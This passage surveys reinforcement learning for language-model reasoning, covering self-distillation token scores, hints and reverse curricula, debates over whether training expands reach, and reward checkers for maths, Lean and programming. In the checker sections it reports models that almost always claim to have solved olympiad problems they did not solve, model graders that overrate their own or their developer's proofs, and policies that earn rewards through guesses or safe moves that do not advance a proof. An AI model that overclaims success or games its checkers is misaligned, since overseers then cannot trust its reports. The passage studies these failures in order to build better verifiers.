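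Training with the token score made performance much worse. GRPO with outcome rewards alone reached 64.2%, while five variants that added the score to the outcome advantage, limiting its influence in different ways, reached between 24.2% and 33.9%. These figures are imprecise because they come from 30 problems with four attempts at each, but even the smallest gap, 30 points, has a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 43. A separate analysis suggests this may be partly because the uninformative score had most of its effect where the reasoning could go in several directions. The tenth of tokens where the policy was least certain received 57% to 71% of the total token-level weight.

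All five variants turned off the token score when every attempt in a group had the same result. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against mixing this score into groups that already have a usable outcome reward, but it didn't test the score in groups where every attempt failed, which have no outcome signal to corrupt.

On multiple-choice biology questions, the same check gave the opposite result. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO and showed the teacher only the correct answer. The AUC was 0.924 when the model answered without extended reasoning and 0.813 with it. Accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose by similar amounts, from 31.5% to 58.3% without extended reasoning and from 26.3% to 54.3% with it. Some of the separation may come from the end of the attempt, since a teacher shown that the answer is B will assign a higher probability to a final "B". Adhinarta and colleagues'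 biology runs suggest that such gains can be narrow. SDPO raised biology accuracy from 30.5% to 52.5%, slightly more than GRPO did, but cut physics accuracy from 59.2% to 37.8%.

Nguyen and colleagues propose measuring a token score's AUC, or how well it separates correct from failed attempts, before trusting it. The test needs only attempts whose results are known. It is a reasonable minimum because if each token's score were the exact log-ratio of values, the scores in an attempt would add up to a total that depends only on the final result and the starting value, so correct attempts at a problem would always score higher than failed ones. Passing the test shows much less than failing it, though. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, which separates correct from failed attempts at a problem perfectly but doesn't show where the mistakes are.

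They recommend two further checks. One is to score each attempt with feedback written about a different attempt, because feedback that describes an attempt can make its tokens more likely just by matching them. On AIME, swapping the feedback lowered the AUC from 0.588 to 0.512 with one kind of feedback and to 0.416 with another. The other is to trace what the loss does to the score, since subtracting a baseline can turn a positive score into a negative advantage.

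### When the solution isn't what helps

Self-distillation can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to hindsight. In OPSD, a version for mathematics, the teacher's prompt includes a reference solution. In the set-up with the largest gains, the teacher also runs in the model's "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning, while the policy under training runs without it. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) showed the teacher only the problem. The policy then scored higher than with the solution, by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion. Adhinarta and colleagues likewise found that the solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities. OPSD seems mainly to transfer the reasoning style of the model's thinking mode to its non-thinking mode.

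A teacher that knows the solution can harm a model that already reasons at length. Such a teacher is unlikely to write "wait" or try a second approach, so training the model towards its predictions makes those habits rarer. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that this can weaken the search that long reasoning depends on. Hübotter and colleagues also saw reasoning get shorter, but considered it an improvement. On one chemistry question, their GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait", and got the answer wrong, while their SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Both observations can be right, because cutting out circular reasoning helps on a multiple-choice question, but a hard proof may need several false starts.

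### Writing a critique first

The judge in the Salesforce tests wrote out an analysis, whereas the teacher only assigned probabilities to existing text. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* that this difference explains the failures. Finding a mistake requires comparing the attempt with the solution line by line, which a model that only scores the next token cannot do.

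Researchers marked the errors in failed attempts at logic puzzles and competition mathematics, using one language model to flag sentences and two others to confirm them. A teacher model with the reference solution in its prompt hardly changed its predictions at those errors compared with correct sentences. The researchers then gave models the same solution and asked them to list the mistakes with quotations. Qwen3-1.7B, which had written the attempts, quoted a sentence within five sentences of a marked error in 18% to 21% of cases, Qwen3-8B in 22% to 27%, and GPT-5.2 in 57% to 67%. Some of these matches must be luck, because quoting a sentence near an error counted and the prompt encouraged the models to flag too much rather than too little.

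When GPT-5.2's critique replaced the solution in the teacher's prompt, the teacher's predictions changed at the errors. On the logic puzzles, a word such as "Wait" or "Actually" became the top prediction at 23.9% of positions just after an error, compared with 4.9% when the teacher had the solution. The small model's own critiques had a much weaker effect. So a model can locate some of its own mistakes if it first writes about them, but a model with 1.7 billion parameters misses most of them even when given the solution.

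Practice at revising may help a model locate its mistakes. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model revise its failed attempts, told only that they were wrong, then fine-tuned it on about 6,000 revisions that led to correct answers. The model then served as a teacher, giving token-level feedback after seeing an earlier attempt and its result. Average accuracy on eight mathematics and programming benchmarks rose from 49.8% to 60.3%, compared with 53.1% for a GRPO variant with the same computing budget. Fine-tuning on revisions accounted for 7.8 points of the 10.5-point gain. The token-level feedback added only 2.7 points but also halved the length of responses.

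### Replacing the first wrong step

InT, the method from Yang and colleagues, uses a written comparison directly instead of turning it into token scores. The model reads its failed attempt beside a reference solution, checks each step, picks out the first wrong one and writes a replacement for it. The replacement is usually under 200 tokens, while full attempts average nearly 7,000. Yang and colleagues discard replacements that give away the final answer. They fine-tune the policy on the correct steps before the error plus the replacement, then run ordinary GRPO with outcome rewards.

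InT is designed for problems from which GRPO can learn almost nothing. On its set of olympiad-level problems, every attempt failed in more than 80% of groups at the start of training. More than 60% of first errors came after the fiftieth step, too late for an opening hint to help.

One experiment tested whether the replacements help. It used 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times in a row, and had the model continue 32 times from different starting points.

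| Starting point | Successful attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.098% | 40 |
| Correct beginning | 0.073% | 31 |
| Correct beginning and the original wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Correct beginning and a replacement written without the solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| Correct beginning and a replacement written with the solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Deleting the mistake made almost no difference, because the policy still failed when it continued. On problems this hard, the policy needs to know both where an attempt went wrong and what to write instead, and most of the correction came from the reference solution. The rise from 0.07% to 1.56% therefore measures the value of a well-placed hint as much as the model's ability to find its own errors. The table is also evidence against rewarding correct beginnings, as VPPO does, on the hardest problems, because continuing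 from a correct beginning was no better than starting again.

InT and reinforcement learning together raised accuracy from 11.7% to 25.6% on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad questions with short answers. Reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5%, so the interventions added about two points. Averaged over four test sets, the model scored 25.1% before training, 32.0% after reinforcement learning alone and 34.9% with InT added. The difference was much larger on the hard training problems, where the model scored 28.8% with InT and 13.5% without it.

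Results depend heavily on how training uses a reference solution. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model directly on the reference solutions before reinforcement learning, it scored 11.6% on IMO-AnswerBench after both stages, no better than before training. The solutions were written in a style the model would rarely produce, and imitating them disrupted its existing reasoning. InT instead changes one step in text that is otherwise the model's own.

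### Learning from specialist teachers

The teacher can also be a different model that is better at the task. Several large models of 2026 use on-policy distillation to combine specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, with the relevant specialist scoring every token of the policy's own attempt. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives the advantage as

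$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha\, A_{\text{outcome}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the ordinary outcome advantage. The first term has the same form as SDPO's, but the specialist needs no hint in its prompt, because training has already changed its parameters. The combined model matched or beat the best specialist in most areas.

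This log-ratio is easier to justify as a measure of credit than the one from a hint. Adhinarta and colleagues describe an ideal teacher that multiplies the probability of every successful attempt by the same factor relative to the failures. They prove that training towards this teacher moves the policy in exactly the direction of the policy gradient. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift aims to produce such a teacher, so a well-trained specialist should come fairly close, but a model with a solution in its prompt may not. Adhinarta and colleagues found that the updates from SDPO and OPSD on Qwen3 models often pointed away from the policy gradient on held-out problems.

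But the specialists had to learn their skills first. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes fine-tuning each one on examples from its area and then training it with GRPO. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists trained with verifiable rewards, and a method that omits the outcome term because the reward is "already implicit" in the specialists' probabilities. The token-level feedback therefore passes on what the specialists learned largely from scores for whole attempts. If no specialist can solve a problem, the final model still gets feedback on every token, but there is no reason to expect that following it will lead to a solution.

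## Whether training can find solutions the starting model almost never produces

Researchers disagree about whether training on outcome rewards lets a model find solutions it couldn't reach before, or only makes it produce more often the solutions it already found occasionally. One argument for the second view is that when every sampled attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from outcome rewards.

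### Success in one attempt and in many

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. For a problem with pass rate $p$ it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and a model's score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is close to 100%, because with 256 attempts per problem it will solve practically all of them. Training then raises the pass rate to 50% on 80 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. Pass@1 rises to 40%, while pass@256 falls to 80%. If the pass rate had risen to 50% on all 100 problems, pass@256 would have stayed close to 100%. A large gain in accuracy can therefore shrink the set of problems the model can solve in 256 attempts, or leave it unchanged.

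In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the starting models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed ahead of its starting model as the number of attempts grew.

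Lucky guesses could produce some of this. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a 23% chance of hitting it at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems the models had solved. The starting model had at least one sound derivation for five of the six problems, and the trained model for four. The same crossover appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Guessing inflates the scores at large $k$, but it doesn't explain the result.

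Their claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the starting model has weaker support. It rests partly on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a model on average, for responses to two problems. Perplexity can stay low even when a response contains a few very unlikely tokens. If the starting model gives a probability of 10% to each of 40 tokens in a 1,000-token response, the perplexity is only about 10% higher than if it had given them a probability of 100%, yet the chance of producing all 40 is $10^{-40}$. Other wordings may express the same solution, so this number doesn't show that the solution is out of reach either.

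The result is good evidence about the models and training runs of early 2025. Most of the mathematics models had trained on GSM8K and MATH, and the runs that compared algorithms used eight attempts per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per attempt. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the outcome. They also point out that generating tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, so saying that a model "can" solve a problem means little without specifying how many attempts it gets.

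### Longer training and newer tests

ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a model for longer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this expanded what the model could solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the starting model did poorly.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) tested ProRL's second version and 19 other released models on physics and mathematics. It divided each gain in accuracy into finishing (answering before the token limit), reliability (being right once finished) and reach. Reach is the trained model's success on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same measure with the two models swapped. The subtraction matters because a model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts will still fail all eight 43% of the time.

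Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only five. In most of the others, the starting model succeeded when given more attempts. For problems the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts, a language model identified the step that made the trained model's solution correct. All 26 such steps also appeared in the starting model's attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model stated the step in its wrong attempts but failed to carry it out.

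This test is stricter than comparing accuracies, but it may understate what outcome rewards can do. The starting models had already learned from stronger reasoning models, the kind of training that widened coverage in Yue and colleagues' comparison. The definition of reach also excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens. If those counted as unsolved, the figure for ProRL's second version would be 6.7 points. Results on physics problems are also weak evidence about letter puzzles.

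The loss of coverage at large $k$ may be avoidable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter starting model write AIME solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. As in Akgül and colleagues' experiment, this recovered most of the gain in accuracy. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so most of the accuracy gain did not require losing the starting model's variety. Because the mixture runs both models at every token, it is useful as a diagnostic but takes too much compute to be a practical substitute for the trained model.

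### Learning from zero successes

Tasks that the starting model never solves give a more direct test. Sun and colleagues built such tasks from an old browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it. One family of puzzles asks for a factory that accepts every tape containing a given sequence of colors. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

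GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress, as the theory predicts. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests that each program passed. This reward stopped helping after about 100 updates, but by then some attempts succeeded completely, though fewer than 1%. They switched back to the pass/fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then jumped to nearly 100% on both training and test puzzles.

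Memorized solutions and lucky guesses don't explain this well, so it is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to reliably solve problems it almost never solved before. Partial credit got the training started, however, so the result doesn't show that a pass/fail reward would be enough alone. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts are also consistent with an average pass rate of up to about 0.02%, which is higher than that of the forty-step problem. On a harder family of puzzles from the same game, partial credit never led to a complete solution.

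### New solutions from known steps

Part of the disagreement depends on whether one counts steps or whole solutions. In the forty-step problem, a policy that gets each step right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the policy has a 13% chance in a single attempt. The policy could already do every step most of the time, but complete solutions were practically unobtainable before training and are fairly common after it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that training on solvable sub-tasks builds reasoning paths that the starting model lacked.

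This works only if the policy can also combine the steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Training generalized to larger sets of numbers and to unseen expression structures, though some deeply nested structures stayed difficult. *OMEGA* (2025) reports less success in mathematics. Models trained on two skills separately often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but they did not reliably improve on problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

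Reinforcement learning seems to help much more when the model has already seen examples of skills being combined. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that knew the individual skills but had seen no combined examples did not improve. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast on chains of four text operations. Outcome rewards alone left accuracy below 3%. After supervised training on combined examples, the model started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 50% with half as many tokens.

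Training may find rare solutions more easily in programming. Sun and colleagues trained a model on six separate kinds of bouncing-ball simulation, and its success rate on some combinations of them rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. They suggest that a model can combine working pieces of code without a new line of reasoning. Its success rate still stayed near zero on problems that required a different approach, such as setting up a perfectly periodic motion.

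### Starting partway through a solution

If the policy almost never completes a forty-step solution, training can begin closer to the end. The trainer gives the policy the first part of a correct solution and rewards it for finishing correctly. Providing the first thirty steps leaves ten, which raises the chance of success from 0.013% to 10.7%.

| Steps supplied | Chance of success | Groups of 16 that all fail |
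|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 98% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 83% |
| 30 | 10.7% | 16% |
| 35 | 33% | 0.2% |

Once the policy has learned the last ten steps, the starting point can move back by ten. If the policy now gets each of those last steps right 99% of the time, its chance of success from step 20 is 9.7%, not 1.2%. After two more such moves, it starts from the beginning of the problem and has a 7.9% chance of solving it. The first success at each of the four stages takes about 9 to 13 attempts on average, compared with 7,500 if training starts with the whole problem. The number of stages grows in proportion to the length of the solution, while the number of attempts needed without stages grows exponentially.

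*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with five or six starting points per worked solution. Moving strictly from the last starting point to the first was barely better than ordinary reinforcement learning, because accuracy dropped each time the starting point changed. Mixing all the starting points throughout training beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points across eight reasoning tasks.

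The steps in real solutions vary more in difficulty than those in the table. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy often stayed near zero until the supplied part of the solution contained a key idea, then rose sharply. Suppose the policy finds one crucial step only 1% of the time and gets each of the other 39 steps right 99% of the time. Supplying the solution up to just before the crucial step hardly helps, but including that step raises the chance of success from 0.7% to at least 68%.

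Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts. They kept sampling from the model until it solved each one, cut those solutions at random points, and trained the model both to finish them and to solve the original problems. Counting the computation used for sampling, accuracy on the original problems ended more than 45 points above the strongest alternative, which fine-tuned the model on the same solutions before reinforcement learning. On new competition problems, the method's lead generally grew with the number of attempts, so it did more than make familiar successes more frequent. Because every solution came from the starting model, the experiment shows that training can make an extremely rare success common, but not that it can create solutions the starting model could never produce.

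### Whether the skill survives without the help

All these methods need a correct solution, whereas an outcome reward needs only a way to check the result. If even long sampling finds no solution, one has to come from a person or a stronger model. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used human solutions to problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed 128 times. They gave the model the shortest opening of each solution that let it succeed at least once, and trained it on an equal mix of problems with and without these openings. In 16 unaided attempts, the trained model solved about 10% more of the hard problems than one trained the ordinary way. Remedies that require no solution, such as rewarding more varied token choices or optimizing pass@k directly, did not make more problems solvable.

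The policy never learns to imitate the supplied text, so it isn't obvious why training with that text should improve its unaided attempts. Qu and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning models often going back over earlier steps, which means an aided attempt also works through parts near the start of the problem that the policy can reach unaided. When they tested this by telling the model to continue without restating any of the supplied text, its performance improved with the help but got worse without it. Setlur and colleagues found that unaided performance improved even when they trained only on partly solved problems, though this took longer when the supplied parts were very long. On one problem, the policy gradually switched from the theorem used in the supplied text to another that had appeared in fewer than 2% of its early responses.

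In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, a controller adjusts how much of the solution the policy sees so that about half of its attempts succeed, then phases this help out over roughly the last fifth of training. On new problems from the same source, without any help, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 2.1 times the accuracy of one trained with GRPO on the same computing budget. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.6.

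A hint can also point to a method without containing the solution's text. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a problem that asks for the sum of all number bases $b$ above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base $b$, 17 means $b+7$ and 97 means $9b+7$, so $b+7$ must divide $9b+7$. A useful hint would be to subtract a multiple of $b+7$, which leaves 56 and reduces the problem to finding the divisors of 56. The policy still has to find the bases, 21 and 49, and add them. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the hint-writer as well, and rewards it for hints whose lessons are likely to carry over to unaided attempts. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes using hints to train a large model, adding partial outlines of the reasoning to hard problems and revealing less of them as the model improves.

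However, transfer to new problems can fail. Yang tried five ways of giving an 8-billion-parameter model the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved. The model's behavior changed during training, but in this small experiment it did no better on new problems than with plain reinforcement learning. Two released models trained with such help, QuestA and the one from *KnowRL* (2026), had a reach of at most 1.8 points in Yang's tests. There is therefore better evidence that such help teaches models to solve the training problems unaided than that it lets them solve new problems that were previously out of reach.

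### Ordering problems by difficulty

Training on easier problems doesn't require a solution to the hard one. It works by making individual steps more accurate before the model has to combine them in a long problem, as when Motwani and colleagues trained on progressively longer chains. But the easier problems have to exercise the right skills. Sun and colleagues trained one model to match tape patterns and another to compare numbers encoded in the tape before moving both to the color-sequence puzzles. The two intermediate tasks were about equally hard, but only pattern matching led to near-complete success on the puzzles.

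Adding unrelated easy problems can hurt training on hard ones. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the policy improved quickly on the easy problems but then leveled off on the hard ones, doing worse on them than when trained on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to interference, since all problems share the same parameters and the updates favor problems that already earn rewards. The same process could explain why trained models fail at large $k$ on some problems that the starting model solves.

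Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined ordering problems by difficulty with training on a teacher's solutions. They sorted problems by how many attempts the current model needed for its first success, up to 256. They then fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability and ran GRPO on problems in a suitable difficulty range. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, averaged over five models and three benchmarks, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The comparison doesn't show how much ordering contributed, because the source of solutions changed too. Two of the benchmarks were also AIME sets, where correct guesses can raise pass@256.

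### Proofs of open problems

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved results for which no one could have supplied a worked solution. In October the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved, starting from a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes about $n^{9/4}$ arithmetic operations and no fewer. The proof combines a faster method, which OpenAI had published in October, with a matching lower bound.

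However, a proof can be new to mathematics even if the model could have found it before reinforcement learning. Pretraining, worked examples and distillation also affect what a model can do, and a model with a tiny pass rate will succeed without further training if the search is large enough. To measure what outcome rewards contributed, a developer would have to give the model as it was before reinforcement learning the same tools, proof checking and number of attempts, and see whether it also found the proof.

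## What the checkers can tell in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming

Outcome rewards in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming come from checkers that examine different parts of an attempt and make different errors, so the main obstacle to training also differs across the three fields.

| Check | What it examines | When it responds | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
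| Answer key | The final answer | At the end | Passes right answers from wrong reasoning |
| Trained proof verifier | A whole written proof | At the end | Misses flaws or invents them |
| Lean, a proof checker | Every move in a formal proof | After each move | Can certify a proof of the wrong statement |
| Test suite | A program's output on chosen inputs | Once the program runs | Passes programs that fail on other inputs |

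### Why false passes matter most on hard problems

Suppose that a share $p$ of attempts is right and that the check also passes a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Among the attempts that earn the reward, the share that deserves it is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}.$$

| Attempts that are right | $f$ = 0.1% | $f$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 10.7% (the ten-step problem) | 99.2% | 92.3% |
| 0.013% (the forty-step problem) | 11.7% | 1.3% |

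A blind guess at an AIME answer is right 0.1% of the time. Such guesses hardly matter on the ten-step problem, but on the forty-step problem they would earn the reward about seven times as often as real solutions. A check that works well on ordinary problems can therefore reward mostly flawed reasoning on the hardest ones, where correct solutions are most valuable.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

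An answer key can't show whether a correct answer was derived or guessed, and many problems ask for a proof, so they have no final answer to check. In spring 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models trained largely on final answers could write proofs. Eleven reasoning models attempted the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) four times each. Two judges with olympiad experience marked each solution out of seven points, for a maximum total of 42.

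DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 79.8% on AIME, averaged 2.0 points out of 42. Six other models did no better, and the seven models' 168 solutions included only one perfect proof. A later version of R1 came first with 12.6 points.

USAMO problems are much harder than AIME problems, which explains part of the gap. But some of the errors look like habits that grading only the final answer would reward. Models often noticed a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which is a good way to find a numerical answer but doesn't prove anything. They also almost always claimed to have solved the problem. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers met the condition, then gave just "2" as its boxed final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxing habit to reinforcement learning that rewards final answers. That seems plausible, but they didn't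 train a model without such rewards for comparison.

Language models also graded the solutions in place of the human judges, using the marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human judges. o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favored solutions from OpenAI's models. Training a policy on rewards from graders like these would mostly have taught it to write convincing errors.

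### Training a verifier for written proofs

DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier for proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with 17,503 contest problems and had experts score model-written proofs. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with small gaps 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis of a proof and then score it, and it received a higher reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

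This reward had the same weakness as an answer key, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while citing a mistake that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

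The policy then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Leaving out a check on the format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the policy gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of the self-assessment. With $m = 1$, the reward works out as follows.

| Proof | Policy's own verdict | Reward |
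|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

The rule penalizes false claims of success, the most common failure in the USAMO study. It also produces a signal when every proof in a group is wrong. If three of eight failed attempts admit the failure, those three get a positive advantage. But the update teaches honesty rather than how to prove the theorem, and GRPO also applies the positive advantage to the flawed proof that precedes the admission.

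As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyze each new proof many times and the meta-verifier confirm or reject the flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score as its label, and if it confirmed no flaws, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human labels. The labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks, but if every analysis missed a flaw, the proof would enter the training data labeled as correct and train the next verifier to accept that flaw.

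The finished system wrote 64 proofs per problem, analyzed each 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts who marked its proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

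Repeated checking works well when a verifier's misses are independent. A verifier that detects a particular flaw only 10% of the time would then miss it in all 64 analyses about 0.1% of the time. If the verifier can't detect that kind of flaw at all, 64 analyses are no better than one.

### Written proofs in 2026

Other developers have since adopted the approach. MiniMax's *MaxProof* combines a trained verifier with repeated refinement. With it, the company's M3 model scored above the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USAMO. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 points at that year's IMO (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The best AI score a year earlier was 35, achieved by both Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

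The low scores of early 2025 are therefore out of date. A perfect score shows that a model can write proofs that experts accept, but it doesn't show which reward taught the model to do so. Marking flawed proofs is also a different skill from writing good ones. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested marking separately in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and inserted errors that should lose a known number of points, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. They then compared 20 models with expert graders.

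None of the models agreed with the experts as closely as two experts agreed with each other. The experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time, though they were within one point 85% of the time. Ospanov and colleagues reduced the models' marking error by 14% compared with the best earlier method, without retraining the models. They had a model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then judge the arguments repeatedly, with more judgments for the marks that seemed most plausible.

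The test covers only six problems. It may also overstate how well the graders catch errors, because the errors didn't come from a policy trained to get past them.

### What Lean reports, and what a legal move is worth

Formal proof avoids this problem by replacing the judge with a program. In Lean, definitions, statements and proofs are all code. A proof is a sequence of moves called tactics, and after each one Lean either reports an error or shows the goals that remain, as Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes a goal without proving it, so a trainer has to reject any proof that contains `sorry`.

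Lean checks only whether each step is legal, so its verdicts are not a perfect process reward, even though they cover every step and the policy can't manipulate them. Suppose the goal is to prove the statement "$2+2=5$ or $2+2=4$". The tactic `left` selects the first equation as the one to prove, `right` selects the second, and `rfl` proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same value.

| Move | Lean's response | Remaining goal |
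|---|---|---|
| `left` | Accepted | $2+2=5$ |
| `right` | Accepted | $2+2=4$ |
| `rfl` | Error | Unchanged |

Both `left` and `right` are legal, and both leave a single goal. One more move finishes the proof after `right`, but no sequence of moves can finish it after `left`. Choosing `left` therefore lowers the value, or chance of success, to zero, but Lean reports no error until a later move fails.

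Counting the remaining goals doesn't help either. To prove "A and B", a sensible first move splits the statement into two goals, so the count goes up although the proof has advanced.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses a reward based on Lean's verdicts that has this limitation. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the erroneous tactic and everything after it get −0.1. The method subtracts the group's average success rate from these values and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage at the first token of each tactic. If a proof goes wrong by choosing `left` but the first error occurs at the next tactic, `rfl`, then `rfl` gets a larger penalty than the choice that made the proof fail.

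Kim and Yun trained provers with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 problems. The table shows the share of problems that one of them, STP, solved within 64 attempts on miniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems.

| Training of the STP prover | Solved on miniF2F |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 56.7% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% |
| Tactic reward only | 56.8% |
| Both | 59.2% |

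Combining tactic and outcome rewards worked best on miniF2F, but it solved only about three more of the 244 test problems than the outcome reward alone. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, the two scored the same with this prover, and the combination was about one point ahead with another. Tactic rewards alone barely helped on miniF2F, probably because a policy can earn them with safe moves that don't advance the proof.

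Lean's check can also go wrong in training because long proofs take time to check, and trainers count any proof that exceeds a time limit as a failure. In the experiment, a 5-second limit gave the worst results because too many attempts ran out of time, while a 15-second limit worked best overall.

### Search, variants and smaller goals

The successful provers of 2024 and 2025 relied more on increasing the share of attempts that succeed than on scoring legal moves. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, treats proving as a game. A language model proposes moves, and AlphaZero, the algorithm that had mastered chess and Go, searches through the positions they lead to. If `left` doesn't lead to a proof, the search can return to that point and try `right`. The language model then trains on each verified proof.

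When a move splits a goal in two, both parts need proofs. AlphaProof's search gives such a move the reward of its hardest part, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on an account by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the system. A split into a trivial goal and a nearly impossible one therefore earns little credit for the trivial goal.

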